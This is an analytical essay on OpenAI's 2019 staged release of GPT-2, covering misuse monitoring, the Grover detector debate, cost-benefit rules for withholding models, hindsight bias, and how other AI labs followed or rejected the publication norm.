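OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. It saw people discussing how to misuse the model, apparently prompted by the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November OpenAI had found a few explicit plans and some talk of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the software to carry them out.

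Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring would miss sophisticated criminals and state agencies, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. This gap is a limited problem for judging the delay, because the misusers OpenAI was least able to detect were also the most able to train their own model, so withholding GPT-2 would have delayed them least. The monitoring did cover the amateurs whom a delay could stop, and it found very little misuse.

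Clearer cases came later. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media comments for covert influence campaigns, including one that probably originated in China. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in cyberattacks on about thirty organizations, a few of which were broken into.

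The influence campaigns are close to what OpenAI feared in 2019, and GPT-2 could have written some of the comments if a person had sorted through its output as Weiss did. But GPT-2 could only continue a text, and could not reliably follow instructions, keep up a conversation in character or operate other software. Even for spam, Solaiman and colleagues found that GPT-2 needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. Break-ins were not on OpenAI's 2019 list. Misuse in 2025, or with stronger models in 2026, supports the forecast that people would turn language models to these ends, but it adds almost nothing to the estimate of what GPT-2 would have done in the spring of 2019.

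### Grover and the case that withholding weakens defense

The harm avoided also has to be weighed against what defenders lost, which Zellers argued was greater. He told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it". He reasoned that if researchers could not study strong text generators, they would have no defense when an adversary built a better one.

Grover was his team's attempt to provide that answer. The team borrowed threat modeling, a computer security method in which defenders work out what an attacker would do, and built the kind of generator a propagandist would want. They trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles, along with each article's website, date, authors and headline. Unlike GPT-2, Grover let a user supply a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", name a newspaper whose style to copy, and get a matching article.

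Zellers and colleagues had people rate articles on trustworthiness from 1 to 3. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news, but its rewrites of human-written propaganda scored higher than the originals, averaging 2.42 compared with 2.19. The team then trained Grover to tell its own articles from human ones. It was right 92% of the time, while the best existing detectors reached 73%. The team concluded that the best defense against a generator is the generator itself, so developers should release strong ones.

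Zellers gave further reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover and GPT-2 were not yet good enough, or easy enough to control, to do serious damage. A serious adversary, he argued, would have far more than the $35,000 that Grover cost and would train a bigger model. Researchers needed the weights to prepare for that, because a restricted website would not let them explore the different ways an attacker might adapt a model.

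Zellers's team released the code, the smaller generators and the detectors at once, but at first shared the largest generator only with research teams it had vetted. More than 30 teams had received it by the time he wrote, while OpenAI had four partners. Zellers called his own vetting far from ideal, because it took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone. The team published the largest generator in September, saying that other large models were available by then.

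The 92% figure is weaker support for his conclusion than it seems. It comes from a Grover detector with 1.5 billion parameters, several times more than its rivals had. When both detectors had 355 million parameters, Grover was about 80% accurate against the largest generator and a detector based on GPT-2 was 70% accurate, a smaller margin. Grover was also less accurate whenever the generator was larger than the detector, which is the situation Zellers expected with a rich adversary.

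OpenAI's detection work also suggests that defenders may not need the generator. Its best detector used RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and consistently outperformed a GPT-2 detector of the same capacity. Detectors learn from examples of machine-written text, so defenders could do a good deal with the samples OpenAI had published in May, which included text from the models it was withholding.

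Zellers has the stronger argument about fine-tuned models. Published samples cannot cover every version an attacker might make, and the Middlebury team needed the weights to find out how badly detectors performed on its extremist text. The team got the weights under contract, so some of the defensive research went ahead during the delay, but only for the few groups with an agreement.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

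The idea that openness strengthens defense comes from computer security. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they commonly warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. Gokaslan pointed out to Shevlane that this wait often lasts only about a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same reasoning holds for AI, using Grover as one of their main examples.

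Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps those skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not to produce it, a range the two researchers call the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what a laboratory publishes. A paper helps experts, code helps less skilled programmers, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. OpenAI published its paper but not its large models, so it withheld what this last group needed.

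Zellers's argument about rich adversaries does not account for these people. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a state might build its own model, but say one should consider all likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a good defense exists, what it costs and how easily it spreads. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically, but other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software update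 can change.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that detection can offset the help that publication gives to misuse. Attackers can train a generator to evade a public detector, and Zellers's team found that fake articles that got past Grover's filter were harder to catch afterward unless the detector was given many new examples. The defenders who matter most may also gain little from publication, since a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers who could make the same discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security.

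Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is a good reply to the claim that openness always favors defense, but it does not show that withholding GPT-2 was worthwhile. They offer reasons but no measurements, and they deliberately leave out the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security. The Medicaid experiment also fits their pattern poorly, because the weakness was in a website and a simple technical change would have made the attack much harder.

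They also disagree with one part of the calculation. They think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore how likely another group is to publish the same thing soon, and should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That may be a good rule for making the decision, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by saying that another soon would. But an estimate of the harm that one delay avoided still has to count only the harm avoided before OpenGPT-2 appeared.

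### Why an absence of harm settles so little

Critics of the delay often point out that nothing terrible happened. That would be expected if nobody had wanted to misuse GPT-2, but also if the delay had stopped those who did, or if they had misused it without being caught.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of seeing no harm was 90% if the delay prevented serious misuse and 95% if there was no serious misuse to prevent. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing no harm, put the chance that the delay worked at about 49%. The estimate barely changes because seeing no harm was likely in both cases, so the observation supports defenders of the delay no more than it supports critics.

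The weeks after a good copy became available are more informative. Anyone could download OpenGPT-2 from 22 August, so people waiting to misuse such a model could have started then. About eleven weeks later, on 5 November, OpenAI reported that it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that m was small, at least among people whose activity OpenAI could observe. The evidence is not conclusive, because turning a model into a working spam or propaganda operation takes time, and the public already had the 774 million parameter version, which was nearly as convincing.

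The delay therefore probably avoided little harm, but it may not have deprived users of much either. People were already using the smaller models to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry. If the largest model offered misusers only a modest improvement, the same was probably true for everyone else. The delay's net benefit could be slightly positive or negative, and there is too little evidence to say which. This does not settle whether OpenAI should have foreseen such a small result in February 2019.

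## Judging by what was known at the time or by how things turned out

People can judge a decision ex ante, by what its makers could have known, or ex post, by how things turned out. The two judgments can conflict. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has made a bad decision with a good result. GPT-2 apparently did little harm, but withholding it could still have been reasonable in February 2019. In March 2025, Miles Brundage publicly challenged OpenAI's account of why it had withheld the model.

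### The dispute of March 2025

OpenAI has described its caution over GPT-2 as practice for a sudden arrival of AGI. In the version of its page that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called this caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. OpenAI has since changed that word to "outsized", and now says it "initially" didn't release GPT-2.

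Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied on X. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the post but objected to its account of GPT-2. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. In his view, this foreshadowed the company's current policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and adjusting. He said no part of the GPT-2 release had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

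The two accounts differ about why OpenAI was cautious as well as whether it was right to be. In OpenAI's account, GPT-2 was a rehearsal. If the company was deliberately more careful than the model seemed to need, it is unsurprising that the model did little harm, and the reason for such caution disappeared when OpenAI stopped expecting AI to improve in a sudden jump. In Brundage's account, OpenAI was cautious because it didn't know what people would do with GPT-2, and it released larger versions as it learned more. That reason applies to every model whose effects are uncertain, however gradually AI improves.

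Statements from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. On announcement day he said that the world looked increasingly gradual. He also told 80,000 Hours that people overstated the divide between short-term and long-term concerns about AI, and he blamed an overconfident view that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously. OpenAI likewise wrote in its February announcement that concerns like those about GPT-2 might "grow over time".

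But his account fits the later releases better than the original decision, when OpenAI withheld the model without a release schedule. "None of it" is also a strong claim about the motives of a whole organization. Cameron, the senior staff member whom Shevlane interviewed, saw changing publication norms early as a kind of preparation, though for accelerating progress rather than a sudden jump.

Brundage also worried that the passage set up a burden of proof under which a company would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and would otherwise keep releasing models. This is fairer as a criticism of the GPT-2 passage than of the whole post, because OpenAI writes elsewhere in the post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it may limit some future systems to trusted users.

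Even if progress is gradual, learning from one release may not make the next one safe. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them small, but that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author piece from the institute where Shlegeris worked, argues that being able to predict a change does not make it safe. Forecasters generally call progress "continuous" when it follows the trend in past data, and that trend can be steep. OpenAI itself expects AGI to leave the world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s.

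Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with precautions, but thinks OpenAI drew the wrong lesson from GPT-2. He sees GPT-2 as a sharp change in what AI could do, and says nobody knew what would happen if OpenAI published all of it at once. What happened turned out to be "nothing", and he writes that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He adds that AI is improving exponentially, so anyone who refuses to act until the harm is visible will act too late.

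### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%, judging from the same passage. Groups told of a different ending also gave that ending a higher chance than people who didn't know the outcome did.

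Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when one knows what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. People rated the decision more highly when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, though the risk was the same in both versions.

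Someone looking back at GPT-2 can make both mistakes. Hindsight bias makes it hard to recover how strange the model looked in 2019. Cameron told Shevlane in 2020 that "we've all normalised GPT-2", and that its output had been "completely wacky stuff" compared with earlier systems. Outcome bias could lead a critic to judge OpenAI more harshly even after correctly working out how uncertain the risks were at the time. Defenders can be biased too, since knowing that people used ChatGPT for covert influence campaigns in 2025 makes OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses seem wiser than it may have been.

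A harmless release is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk from similar models. It is weaker evidence about whether an earlier estimate was reasonable, because that depends on what information was available at the time and how people used it.

Some criticism dates from February 2019 and so did not rely on hindsight. That month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct, but it objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up and called for a much better release strategy. One AI researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record by 0.8 points on a test of predicting Wikipedia text, "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote in a blog post that the work was squarely in the mainstream of language research.

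Shevlane agrees that the methods were not new, but thinks the quality of GPT-2's writing was. His point weakens the joke, because a small gain on a prediction test can come with a large gain in what a person can do with the text. It still doesn't answer the EFF's complaint. OpenAI's published samples showed what GPT-2 could write, but OpenAI had little evidence that people trying to deceive others would find the model useful.

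### A rule for withholding under uncertainty

An ex ante judgment needs a standard that doesn't depend on the result. A simple one compares the average losses from releasing and withholding, using four quantities:

- p is the probability that the model would cause serious harm if the laboratory released it
- L is the size of that harm
- s is the share of the harm that withholding would prevent
- C is the cost of withholding, including lost research and lost uses

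Releasing the model leads to an expected loss of p × L. If the laboratory withholds it, some harm may still happen through copies or weaker models, so the expected loss is p × (1 − s) × L, plus C. Withholding is better when

p × (1 − s) × L + C < p × L

which simplifies to

p × s × L > C

The lowest probability of harm that justifies withholding is therefore C ÷ (s × L). If C is 1, L is 20 and withholding would prevent all the harm (s = 1), the threshold is 5%. If it would prevent only a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2), the threshold rises to 25%.

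A laboratory that correctly puts the risk at 10%, and can prevent all the harm by delaying, should withhold the model, since it loses 1 by waiting and avoids an expected loss of 2. In nine cases out of ten, the model would have done no harm even if the laboratory had released it immediately. In the tenth, the delay prevents the harm, so outsiders still see nothing go wrong. Over ten such decisions the laboratory loses 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20, but a critic can describe all ten as false alarms.

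Many of the researchers who opposed OpenAI's approach were in effect arguing about s. Shevlane found that people who didn't want new limits on publication spent little time arguing that AI was safe. They mostly said that limits were futile, because others would replicate the models or because nobody could separate the harmful uses from the good ones. A doctoral student at Berkeley told him that people would "just go around" any constraint on the technology. This objection was legitimate given what was known at the time, and OpenAI had conceded part of it in February by writing that others could reproduce its results. Any defense of the decision therefore has to assume that s was well below 1.

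They can reply that C was also low, because OpenAI had published its paper and the smallest model, so researchers and hobbyists already had something to work with. If C were 0.3 instead of 1, the threshold with s at 0.2 would fall from 25% to 7.5%. But publishing the small model also reduced s, since some misusers could use it instead, as Max Weiss did for his Medicaid comments.

OpenAI gave no figures for any of this, so nobody can check whether its decision met the threshold. The risk was plausible and caution sacrificed little, so the decision was defensible, but it was not clearly right, because a skeptic could reasonably have thought that copies would appear within weeks.

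The rule also helps with the argument about the burden of proof. A company that insists on being 90% sure of harm before it withholds a model is in effect assuming that the harm it could prevent is only about 1.1 times as large as what is lost by waiting. That would be a strange assumption for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. At the other extreme, MIRI, in its reply, puts the burden on companies to show that superintelligence will not kill everyone. When the possible harm is that large, even a tiny probability exceeds the threshold. GPT-2 was far from either case, so the argument over it cannot settle how much proof to require for a much more dangerous system.

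### Waiting in order to find out

The rule treats withholding as a single choice, but a laboratory can also wait briefly to learn more. Imagine that p is 10%, L is only 5 and s is 1. Withholding the model for the full period costs 1 and avoids an expected loss of 0.5, so the laboratory should release it. But if it could find out for 0.3 whether the model was dangerous, it would nine times in ten release the model after that short wait. Once in ten it would pay the remaining 0.7 and avoid a loss of 5. The average gain is

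0.1 × (5 − 0.7) − 0.3 = 0.13

so a short test is worth its cost even though a long delay is not.

This is the best argument for the gradual release that Brundage describes. It works only if the laboratory can learn something useful during the wait and is willing to change course. Mowshowitz makes the second condition explicit when he says that iterative deployment is good only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

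He also says that its purpose is to test a model while still being able to turn it off, and that this is what happened with GPT-2, which is only partly right. OpenAI could decide not to publish the next size, but it could not recall the weights it had already published. Mowshowitz says a developer can be more aggressive with a closed deployment than with an open one, because it has better options if something goes wrong. Each GPT-2 release was a test that OpenAI could not undo, so it was sensible to start with the smallest model.

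### Adding the value of norms and practice

Some of the benefits that defenders claim for the delay don't depend on preventing harm from GPT-2. If N is the value of the norm that withholding helps to set, and K is the value of the practice, the rule becomes

p × s × L + N + K > C

and the threshold becomes

(C − N − K) ÷ (s × L)

With C at 1, L at 20 and s at 0.2, the threshold without these benefits was 25%. Adding 0.3 for the norm and 0.2 for practice halves it to 12.5%. If the laboratory raises the two values until they add up to 1, the threshold falls to zero, and under the rule it must withhold every model it builds.

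A laboratory could reach that point without lying. It estimates N and K itself, and both depend on what happens years later. Its staff may get credit for setting a responsible example, while the people who go without the model bear most of C. They may also count the same lesson again at each release, although a tenth delay probably teaches much less than the first. And N would be negative if Clark is right that the slow release provoked copies.

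One partial safeguard follows from the earlier point that neither norms nor practice can justify withholding a model without a credible risk. Instead of adding fixed amounts, the laboratory can let these benefits grow with the risk, setting N + K equal to p × v, where v is what the norm and practice would be worth if harm were certain. The threshold is then

C ÷ (s × L + v)

With v at 4, the threshold is again 12.5%. Multiplying v by ten lowers the threshold to about 2.3%, which is probably too low. But it can never reach zero, so the laboratory always releases a model it knows to be harmless.

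### Right about the risk and wrong about the timing

In his 2024 retrospective, Clark wrote that every use OpenAI had listed in its February announcement, good or bad, had come about. But this mostly happened much later, with far better systems, and the harmful uses had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. Clark thought the most disruptive use was mass-producing low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He compared forecasting AI risks to trading, where an investor who correctly predicts that a price will fall can go bankrupt before it does.

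A temporary delay can prevent only the harm that an early release would cause, so p in the threshold rule has to refer to a limited period. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that people will use language models for serious deception within ten years. If the danger is equally great throughout, the chance of it happening in any given nine months is only about 11%. If the danger rises as models improve, the chance is lower still at the start. The forecaster could be right about the decade and still have too little reason to withhold a model now, since 11% is below the 25% threshold in the example where s is 0.2.

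Clark also explained how OpenAI had misjudged when misuse would spread. Its staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few organizations had comparable skill and money. Misuse spread once the tools were simple enough for other people, much as abuse of synthetic images rose after image generators got easy interfaces. He thought OpenAI should have done more experiments. It had warned about online impersonation but had not tested whether GPT-2 helped people do it.

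These criticisms are more useful for judging the decision than the fact that little happened. OpenAI could have asked in February 2019 who would be able to operate the model, and could have run a small impersonation test before announcing anything. The Cornell research on fake news did provide such evidence, but only during the delay.

His argument about cost is weaker as a criticism of GPT-2. He compared a public estimate of $50,000 for training the model in 2019 with an estimate of $250 for 2024, a roughly 200-fold drop, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. This is a good reason not to rely on withholding a model for five years, but it has little bearing on a delay of several months.

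Clark, by then at Anthropic, drew a broader lesson for regulation, which was to prefer policies that would be useful in any plausible future over ones designed around a single confident forecast, partly because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He still supported the 2019 announcement's proposal that governments track AI capabilities and their effects, and he allowed that significant regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. His view of how serious the misuse had been dates from 2024, before Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude for most of the work in a hacking campaign.

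### What a run of cases could show

It takes many outcomes to show whether a laboratory's estimates are any good. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a laboratory says that each model it withholds has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, while a critic says the chance is 1%. If none of the models turns out to be harmful, an observer who initially thought the laboratory and the critic equally likely to be right could update as follows.

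| Models, none harmful | Chance of this if the risk is 10% | Chance of this if the risk is 1% | Observer's confidence in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 5% |

An observer learns almost nothing about the laboratory's risk estimate from how one model turns out. If thirty models all turn out harmless, the laboratory looks badly wrong. If two or three of the thirty turn out harmful, the results support its estimate, even though at least 90% of its warnings were false alarms.

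Collecting such a record requires observing what each model does once people have it. This can't be observed while a model is withheld, so the evidence has to come from later releases or from copies, and by then defenses may have improved. The record should also include models that the laboratory released at once, because withheld models can reveal excessive caution but not how often the laboratory released a dangerous one.

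The estimates also have to be specific. In February 2019 OpenAI listed four beneficial and four malicious uses that it could anticipate or imagine. If Clark is right that all eight came about, the list is impressive, but it can't be used to test calibration because OpenAI attached no probabilities or dates. It could have given, for example, a 15% chance that investigators would document a large spam campaign using GPT-2 within a year of its full release. Many such forecasts would have let outsiders distinguish a laboratory that was unlucky from one that routinely overestimated risks.

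Thirty models may also provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials. If they are slightly different versions of the same system, whatever makes one harmless probably makes the others harmless too. And if each new model is more capable than the last, a long run without harm is evidence mainly about models that are already obsolete. This is a statistical form of Mowshowitz's warning about exponential progress. A laboratory with an excellent record on weak models still needs a separate estimate of the risk from a strong one, based on tests of that model.

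## Judging the delay by the norms it set

A record of harmless releases can test a laboratory's risk estimates, but not whether its example changed what other developers did. The evidence for that is how those developers handled their own models after February 2019, and why. Several companies held back models like GPT-2 over the following year, but fewer seem to have done so because they thought they had a duty to.

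### How an example becomes a norm

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink trace how norms spread among states, using examples such as women's suffrage and the ban on land mines. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors of a particular kind. A norm differs from a habit because people disapprove of those who break it.

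In their account, a norm first emerges when people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade others to adopt it, usually through an organization. If enough important actors join, the norm reaches a tipping point and then cascades, because the remaining actors face pressure to conform and want others to think well of them. Finally, people internalize the norm and stop discussing it, much as few people now discuss whether women should vote.

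A norm can take a long time to reach a tipping point, and many never do. In the 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early meeting for women's rights, 20 countries adopted women's suffrage. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Among countries, tipping rarely happens before about a third have adopted the norm. But Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why it happens, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction among AI laboratories.

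OpenAI fits the description of a norm entrepreneur, and it could work through the Partnership on AI. Finnemore and Sikkink also observe that people who want to replace a norm may have to break the old one conspicuously, as suffragettes did by smashing the windows of government buildings. The anger of many researchers in February 2019 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's attempt to set a new norm failed.

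They also suggest looking for a norm in the explanations people give for breaking it. The United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. Similarly, if a developer published a large model in 2019 and took trouble to justify doing so, that may also be evidence that expectations had changed.

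### What kind of precedent GPT-2 was

Jack Clark said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that researchers would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research if they were ever to build artificial general intelligence. AI had no such examples, he said, so OpenAI was trying to set a precedent.

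In his 1987 article *Precedent*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that precedent concerns future decisions as well as past ones. Whoever decides today's case should expect later decision-makers to treat it as a guide. This may be a reason to decide a minor case with more care than it deserves by itself.

Precedent in Schauer's sense is stronger than persuasion. In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, he argues that judges bound by a precedent must follow it even when they think it was wrong. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, calls such a precedent a "content-independent" reason, meaning that its force comes from a court having made the decision, not from the quality of the court's argument.

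AI researchers had no court to make one lab's decision binding on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, people outside the law are not normally bound even by their own past decisions, although they may be if others have relied on those decisions or come to expect the same again. OpenAI's decision could therefore bind other researchers only as far as they respected OpenAI or expected criticism for ignoring it.

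Schauer pointed out in 1987 that no two cases are identical, so anyone who follows a precedent has to decide what the earlier case was an example of. A developer could have read GPT-2 as a precedent for withholding any text generator of that size, for releasing models in steps, or for thinking about misuse before publishing. A less welcome reading was that a company may keep its models private as long as it cites safety. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective, but OpenAI had set no threshold that others could use to decide which models to hold back.

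Chip Huyen, the engineer who thought the delay might set a precedent, expected only that people would see staged release "as an alternative option". That is a modest achievement, but it matters if researchers had previously seen no respectable alternative to publishing everything.

### Copying, fear of the press and duty

Two laboratories may withhold similar models for reasons that would lead them to act differently later. A laboratory that is only copying another it respects will probably release its model when the other does, because it has formed no view of its own about the danger.

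A laboratory that delays a release for fear of bad press will hold back as long as reporters are interested, and might help spread the same technology if it could do so discreetly. A laboratory that accepts a duty to consider misuse should behave the same way when nobody is watching and when caution is expensive. If it decides to release, it should be able to say what evidence would have stopped it.

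People often have more than one of these motives, and the first two can develop into the third. Finnemore and Sikkink treat social pressure as the normal way a norm spreads after the tipping point, and repeated behavior may turn into conviction. But someone asking whether the GPT-2 delay will influence decisions about a more dangerous model needs to know which motive was at work, because press attention can vanish within months.

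### Who held back in 2019 and 2020

Shevlane collected the fullest record of what other developers did. He calls OpenAI's staged release a partial success because several groups followed its example, while others knowingly undermined it.

| Developer and date | What it did | Reason, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2019 | Kept back larger models until OpenAI released its own | Fairness to OpenAI, and an expectation that OpenAI would release soon (a staff member) |
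| University of Washington and Allen Institute, May 2019 | Gave the largest Grover only to researchers who asked, until September | To avoid upsetting colleagues who thought such models dangerous (the lead author) |
| Facebook and Harvard, June 2019 | Kept back a 1.4 billion parameter model | None on record |
| AI21, August 2019 | Released only a 345 million parameter version of its text generator | Respect for colleagues, despite disagreeing about the risk (AI21) |
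| NVIDIA, August 2019 | Published training code for an 8.3 billion parameter model, but not the weights | To avoid bad publicity (an OpenAI interviewee) |
| Two Brown University students, August 2019 | Released OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters | To show that replication was easy and give researchers an open model (the students) |
| Salesforce, September 2019 | Released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters | Reproducibility and research on defenses (Salesforce) |
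| Google, January 2020 | Kept back a 2.6 billion parameter chatbot | Unresolved questions about safety and bias (Google) |
| Microsoft, February 2020 | Kept back a 17 billion parameter model | Concern about the risks of text generation (an OpenAI interviewee) |

Seven of the nine held something back, although this is a collection of notable cases and not a random sample.

Hugging Face, which then made a conversational app, held back from releasing a large model before OpenAI did, even though it was publicly committed to open-source AI. A staff member told Shevlane that the company had borrowed a great deal from GPT-2 and that releasing a large model first would be unfair to OpenAI. This is a duty to a fellow researcher, which would have applied equally to a harmless model and ended when OpenAI released its large model.

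AI21, an Israeli company, came closest to following a precedent in Schauer's sense. It wrote that people overemphasized the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It followed OpenAI anyway, out of respect for colleagues "who have thought hard about these issues". But it said it was doing so "for now", which is a weaker commitment than a judge makes to a binding precedent.

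The evidence about the large companies is weaker. Shevlane could not get interviews with the developers of their models, and his account of NVIDIA's and Microsoft's motives comes from Cameron, the senior OpenAI staff member who had wanted to change publication norms. Cameron was in contact with people at other laboratories, including Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, so he may well have known why the companies acted as they did, but he also had a strong motive to believe that OpenAI's campaign had worked.

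Cameron's explanation was that OpenAI had changed how the press treated new AI systems. It had talked about the dangers of its own work so loudly and for so long that other companies had to consider these dangers before an announcement. He was openly describing fear of bad press, and did not claim that NVIDIA had come to share OpenAI's worries.

Microsoft's handling of an earlier chatbot, DialoGPT, suggests that a company could formally comply with a norm of caution by withholding something, without making its model much harder to use. In November 2019 its researchers published the model but left out a small piece of code needed to produce text with it. Other programmers had written replacements, and one of the Microsoft researchers linked to them from the project's page.

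Google's and Microsoft's decisions in early 2020 are nevertheless the best evidence that OpenAI's influence outlasted the delay. Hugging Face had tied its decision to OpenAI's timetable, which ended in November 2019. Google and Microsoft withheld their models two and three months later, when nobody could have accused them of getting ahead of OpenAI by releasing them. Google also gave its own reason, but its concern was a chatbot's unsafe or biased replies rather than people mass-producing fake news. Both models were also larger than GPT-2, so they may have been worth more to a competitor.

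Facebook withheld its poker-playing program Pluribus in July 2019, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. The GPT-2 norm may have been spreading to other kinds of AI, but it is at least as likely that Facebook's staff would have seen this problem without OpenAI, because anyone can understand what a superhuman poker program would do to online poker.

Shevlane attributes part of the pattern to how companies work. Their researchers usually submit papers for internal review, and managers can block publication. They also employ policy staff, lawyers and publicists whose job includes worrying about a release. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish. The 2020 program of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, included more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organizations, and 54% had only academic authors. An example that appealed mainly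 to corporate managers would not have influenced the release of most of these papers.

### The two teams that released their models

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen first wanted to study GPT-2, but could not get access to the large model from OpenAI. They asked for technical advice by emailing some of the researchers who had built it, but received no reply. They never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy staff. They built their own version to test how easily others could replicate GPT-2 and to give researchers an open model to compare with later ones.

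Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He and Gokaslan were following the older norm of making work available for others to check, which they thought served safety better. OpenAI might have avoided their release by giving more researchers access. It limited its partners to keep control of the weights, which gave skilled people who were left out a reason to build their own model.

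Salesforce, a business software company, went further than the students by letting users of its model, CTRL, use a keyword to choose the type of text it produced. One keyword produced text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Many researchers had said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful to propagandists, but this was less true of CTRL.

Salesforce justified this at length in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*. It acknowledged that people could use generated text to influence political decisions or harm individuals by attributing false statements to them. But it argued that researchers needed such models to develop defenses, as in computer security, and that CTRL could help trace which kinds of source a text resembled. It had consulted experts at the Partnership on AI and outside members of its own ethics council.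 The accompanying paper, *CTRL* (2019), added that voluntary moratoriums and self-regulation by scientists were not adequate ways to govern misuse.

The team also asked people not to use the model for purposes such as promoting violence or destroying the environment, but acknowledged that the request was not legally binding.

These justifications are evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. A year earlier, a company releasing a language model would probably not have consulted an ethics council or felt a need to say that it had. But Salesforce recognized a norm of considering misuse and explaining its decision. It rejected the idea that it should wait for OpenAI, and it did not contact OpenAI beforehand.

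Solaiman and colleagues list Salesforce's decision to release CTRL among the first trials of a review process that members of the Partnership on AI were developing with OpenAI's help. So a process OpenAI supported could end with the release of the kind of model OpenAI was still withholding. CTRL counts as a success for the GPT-2 norm if that norm was to think before publishing, but as a plain violation if it was to delay. The review would be stronger evidence of an accepted duty if Salesforce had said what finding would have made it withhold the weights.

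### Google's free computing

Google gave the students free computing through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, a program that lends researchers the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. The Grover and CTRL teams also used Google's cloud and thanked its staff in their papers.

Google had a commercial reason to help. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to the chips it runs on, so researchers who build on a model trained with TPUs will find it easiest to keep using TPUs. Gokaslan told Shevlane that GPT-2 was "really good marketing" for the chips, because for a time it was much harder to train such a model on anything else.

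Connor Leahy's experience suggests how eager Google was to provide computing power. He had all but given up on copying GPT-2 because his chips had too little memory. When Google's staff asked him for feedback, he mentioned the project and said he would need a full TPU pod, a large group of linked chips, and they offered him one. Gokaslan and Cohen applied through the program's website without success, then found someone at Brown who knew the program's head.

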